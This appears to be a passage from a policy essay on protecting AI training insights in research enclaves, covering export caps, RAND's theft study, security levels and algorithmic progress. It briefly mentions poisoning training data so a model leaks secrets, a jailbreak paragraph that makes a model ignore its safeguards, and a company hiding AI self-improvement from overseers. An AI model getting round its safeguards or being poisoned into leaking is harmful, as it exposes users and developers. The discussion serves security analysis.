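The experience of data services suggests that checking outputs need not hinder research much. According to the 2024 guide, the evidence so far does not show that checking blocks useful results. One reason is that good statistics usually describe large groups, which also protects privacy. Checking would probably cause few problems for evaluators who export scores and short reports. It would be harder on interpretability researchers, because their colleagues often need large files of numbers.

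Green and colleagues recommend several practices that would also make review fairer in an enclave. Checkers should look only for security risks and leave the quality of the research to the researchers. If an outside party also wants to see results before release, its opinion should be advisory where possible, and the service should record separately any delay this causes. The promised response time should be close to the time checking takes, because reviews tend to take longer when the deadline is longer.

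A developer could also review larger exports more closely. The risk of weight theft cannot justify holding a short plain-text report for weeks, so a developer would need another reason to do so, such as a training secret that the report might reveal.

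## Training methods and other secrets too small for a cap to stop

The sixth premise, that the weights are the secret that matters, is probably true if the thief could not train a comparable model. A rival with its own data centers might gain more from learning how the developer trained the model. That knowledge can fit in an email, so a cap that allows any research exports would let it through.

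### How small a training secret can be

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's report on protecting weights, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems materially better or cheaper. It might be a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, a method for training a finished model further, or a trick for running it faster. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is public.

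Some insights fit in a sentence. The Chinchilla scaling rule, which takes about 100 bytes to write down, is that a model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion as computing power grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that for 2023 models, this rule reduced the computing power needed for a given quality by a factor of 3.7, assuming that developers had previously followed an older rule. The rule's discoverers published it, but if a developer had kept it secret, no export cap could have protected it.

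The table compares the size of longer secrets with that of the reference model at 4 bits per parameter. The estimates assume 6 bytes per word and 40 bytes per line of code.

| Secret | Approximate size | How many fit in 10 GB | How many times larger the reference model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea explained in 50 words | 300 bytes | 33 million | 1.7 billion |
| Training recipe of 2,000 words | 12 KB | 830,000 | 42 million |
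| Training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code | 2 MB | 5,000 | 250,000 |

Even an export limit of 62.5 megabytes would leave room to send out the whole pipeline 31 times. Someone could also explain the recipe over the phone, without sending a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a 30-minute call as an example of how people can share an insight. At 150 words a minute, that is enough time for 4,500 words.

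A short insight can be very expensive to discover. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A rival that learns the result can skip most of the experiments behind it, and a list of failed ideas would also save it money.

### What RAND's study found

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half in writing. The experts judged which attacks would be feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to the most capable states. The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones rely on people talking or on someone watching or listening:

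- former employees who share what they know
- conversations designed to draw out secrets
- surveillance from outside the building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

The sixth is to poison a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights.

The experts thought even the amateur could feasibly carry out several attacks, including using exposed passwords and exploiting misconfigured systems. They worried most about people, such as a researcher who says too much at a conference. These ratings are the experts' judgments rather than counts of real thefts. Because most of the experts specialized in security and the study lists only one with expertise in AI research, the ratings are better evidence of how insights could leak than of how valuable those insights are.

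The study describes insights by six characteristics:

- **Size and complexity:** a few lines of pseudocode are easier to memorize than a large engineering system.
- **Access:** some insights stay within a small team, while many engineers need others to do their jobs.
- **Medium and location:** an insight may be in code, documents, slides or someone's memory.
- **Observability:** outsiders can infer some methods from how a model behaves.
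- **Transferability:** some methods work on many kinds of model and hardware.
- **Shelf life:** other developers may discover or surpass an insight within weeks, or not for years.

Size, access, medium and observability determine how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, which could leak through an overheard phone call. They conclude that insights lack the natural "size defense" that an export cap relies on.

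They therefore make compartmentalization the main defense, dividing a developer's knowledge so that no single person, account or computer holds all of it. In one of their examples, a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe performs with different kinds of data. Without rules, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under a need-to-know rule, the recipe's team sends only a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data. A thief who takes over the researcher's account then gets only the summary.

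The study sets out five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements |
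| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, shielded rooms, travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 cost little, and level 3 starts to slow work down. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates and might require government help. The experts mostly agreed on what the lower levels should contain but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity.

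### Securing insights compared with securing weights

Weights are files, so a developer can decide where they are stored. RAND's earlier framework keeps them on servers and off laptops from its second security level up, which rules out whole categories of attack. Training methods and other insights are much harder to confine because researchers need them on their laptops, discuss them in chat and remember them when they change jobs. To secure insights, a developer has to separate many kinds of knowledge and control what passes between them, whereas securing weights mostly means isolating one asset.

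A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A company that cares mainly about its insights still needs to protect its weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. An export cap therefore gives insights a little indirect protection.

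### What an insight is worth beside stolen weights

Someone who steals a complete set of weights can use the model almost at once if they have enough chips to run it, while someone who steals an insight still has to build a model but can reuse the insight in the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before its publication could have made every later model more useful.

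That rival would also have needed computing power, data and skilled engineers. Analysts put the Chinese developer DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, often cited as proof of what clever methods can do, covers the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. A thief without such resources might still sell the insight to someone who has them.

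In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the amount of computing used in training. Methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computing than others to reach the same score. That gap also reflects good datasets and the use of other models as teachers, so a thief who had only the method would gain less.

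Mertens and colleagues also found that, within a company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their computing power as models at the 10th. Some of this difference reflects models built for special purposes, but it still suggests that knowing a company's methods would not guarantee a rival an efficient model. Tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which warning signs during training to ignore, may explain part of the difference. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that this kind of knowledge is harder for spies to pass on than written instructions.

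Training insights may also be worth more to developers that already have the most chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations save a larger share of computing power as models grow. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the older LSTM design it replaced at one level of quality, and 29 times less at a higher one. Training secrets, which a cap does almost nothing to protect, would therefore help well-funded rivals the most and thieves who cannot train a frontier model themselves the least.

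### How fast training methods improve

The value of a stolen method also depends on how soon the thief would have found something as good. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a threefold reduction per year, based on a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess of about fourfold and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models.

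Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the improvement at about 1.6 times a year, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

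The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure comes from the models that used the least computing power to match a given capability, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out the benefit of better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

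The threefold figure is disputed. The study behind it implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known innovations on small models and added estimates from other research, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at that scale. They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefits grow with computing power, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. But their largest test model had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to large models. In the Epoch AI article, a researcher who worked on one of the disputed estimates now guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

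Suppose a secret method cuts the computing needed for training by 20 percent. If methods in general improve threefold a year, a rival would need just over ten weeks of ordinary progress to save as much. It would need nearly six months if they improve 1.6 times a year, and about five weeks at 10 times. Faster progress therefore makes any single secret less valuable, but it makes a full year's worth of secrets more valuable. On a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion, a year of progress saves $375 million at 1.6 times a year and $900 million at 10 times.

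A thief would rarely gain a whole year, because developers publish some methods and rediscover others. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies have few valuable secrets, since open models are not far behind closed ones despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because some open models may have benefited from copying. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that Chinese companies get a clear boost from distillation, in which they train on the answers of American models, but that their engineers are also innovative and it would be a mistake to assume their progress rests solely on theft.

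### What a researcher can learn without exporting a file

Anyone who works in the environment that holds the weights will learn things that the export ledger doesn't record, the most basic being the model's architecture. A researcher who records activations from every layer can count the model's width and depth. Anthropic's rule that METR may not see the architecture may work for tests of behavior, but it would be nearly impossible to maintain for interpretability research.

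Hyperparameters are the settings chosen for training, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the weights. A configuration file stored next to a checkpoint may list a few dozen of them. System prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, are often a few pages long. A researcher could remember the main points of either.

Test results can be shorter still. One sentence is enough to convey that an unreleased model has doubled its predecessor's score on a programming test, which a competitor might want to know. Knowledge of a model's weaknesses is more dangerous. An evaluator might find a paragraph of text that makes the model ignore its safeguards, and anyone who learned it could use it against the public version until the developer fixed the problem.

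The model could also reveal secrets when a researcher asks it questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant trained on a company's entire codebase might suggest confidential code to employees who aren't allowed to read it. If a developer trained the enclave's model on its own research documents, visitors might extract parts of them. The study recommends controls, from level 2 upward, on using insights as training data.

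Some of these secrets are also poorly protected from the public. Outsiders can infer parts of a model's architecture from its answers and response times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that researchers have also extracted one of the weight tables from OpenAI models through the ordinary paid service. Hiding such details from an evaluator does little to protect them if a determined competitor can work them out from outside.

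Keys and passwords get past a cap just as easily, and they leak often. The study cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contained an unprotected secret such as a password. A developer can replace a leaked key but not a leaked idea. It can also keep keys in special hardware that uses them without revealing them, or split a key so that several people must cooperate to use it. Replacing a key comes too late if a thief has already used it to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights.

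### Remedies and their costs

A need-to-know rule is the least burdensome remedy. An evaluator who tests whether a model can break into computers does not need to know how the developer selected its training data. The rule becomes a greater burden when a project crosses several fields, as AI research often does. At level 5 of RAND's framework, the researcher with the question about training data would not know who works on the recipe. Her request would go through an administrator, two people would prepare a summary, a security officer would review it, and staff would carry it over on a storage device. The rule also hampers outside evaluators, who cannot ask about a problem if they don't know that the relevant part of the training process exists.

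The developer could also keep its training code out of the enclave. Researchers need the weights and the code that runs the model, but most interpretability work does not require the data pipeline or the training settings. Researchers could often use public training software for experiments that retrain the model. Keeping the training code out would protect many of the most valuable insights with little harm to research.

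Withholding the training code would not work for evaluators who are tracing how a model came to misbehave, since they may need it. A developer that refuses to show the code could have its own staff run it on the evaluators' instructions and leave the resulting checkpoints in the enclave. The evaluators would then have to trust that the staff ran what they asked for.

Contracts can cover what people remember, which equipment at the exit cannot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment, along with exit procedures reminding departing employees of their duties. These agreements deter people who have careers and assets to lose. They do nothing against hackers, and a former employee may not realize that a habit learned at work is a trade secret. Broad wording can also discourage evaluators from speaking publicly about safety problems, so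 a developer should state exactly which subjects the agreements cover.

To find out who broke an agreement, a developer can give each group a slightly different version of a document. If a copy leaks, the differences show which group it came from. The study includes this measure at level 4. However, if the altered details are training settings, a team might waste an expensive run on the wrong numbers.

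Delayed publication suits insights that won't stay secret for long. If competitors will probably discover a method within six months, the developer can hold back a paper for that long. But a delay can keep the public from learning about a dangerous flaw. If a report on such a flaw would reveal a training secret, the developer could usually publish the finding without the method. For example, an evaluator can report that a model lied in 12 percent of tests without explaining how the developer trained it.

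### Whether training methods should be secret

One reason to keep training methods secret is the risk of misuse. Some methods for improving a finished model need so little computing power that a small group could apply them to a public model, and an export cap cannot stop such methods from spreading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of high-risk methods. It says that protecting algorithmic secrets is likely more neglected than protecting weights, but leaves the costs an open question.

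Others are mainly concerned about competition between states. Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* accuses the leading American developers of practically handing their secrets to the Chinese government, and compares the situation to that of the physicists who wanted to keep their fission results from Nazi Germany. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model of technological races in which a project with a large lead can spend more on safety. Spies reduce that lead. This argument works only if the leader would use the extra time for safety and the secrets account for much of its lead. The evidence that frontier performance comes mostly from computing power weakens the second assumption.

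Secrecy also keeps useful methods from people who would do good with them. RLHF made models more helpful and also helped developers align them with what people want. If its inventors had kept it secret, other companies might have released models that were harder to control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share. They say it is highly contested whether wider access does more good than harm, and that the answer may change as AI systems gain new abilities.

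Another objection is that secrecy makes developers harder to oversee. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it plausible that a company whose AI systems were rapidly improving their successors would want to keep this secret. Outside overseers might not notice in time, especially if they lacked access to the newest models. Strict compartments could make this worse, because fewer employees would understand the whole project well enough to raise an alarm. RAND's framework calls for protected ways to report wrongdoing from level 2 upward, but these help only if employees can see the wrongdoing.

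Secrecy is easiest to justify for cheap methods that would give public models a dangerous skill, and hardest to justify for methods that make models safer and for evidence that a model is unsafe. Most insights fall in between because they only make training more efficient. It is hard to say how much a developer gains by hiding them, because the rate at which methods improve is disputed. A developer that wants to cut a passage from an evaluator's report should therefore have to show an independent party which method the passage would reveal.
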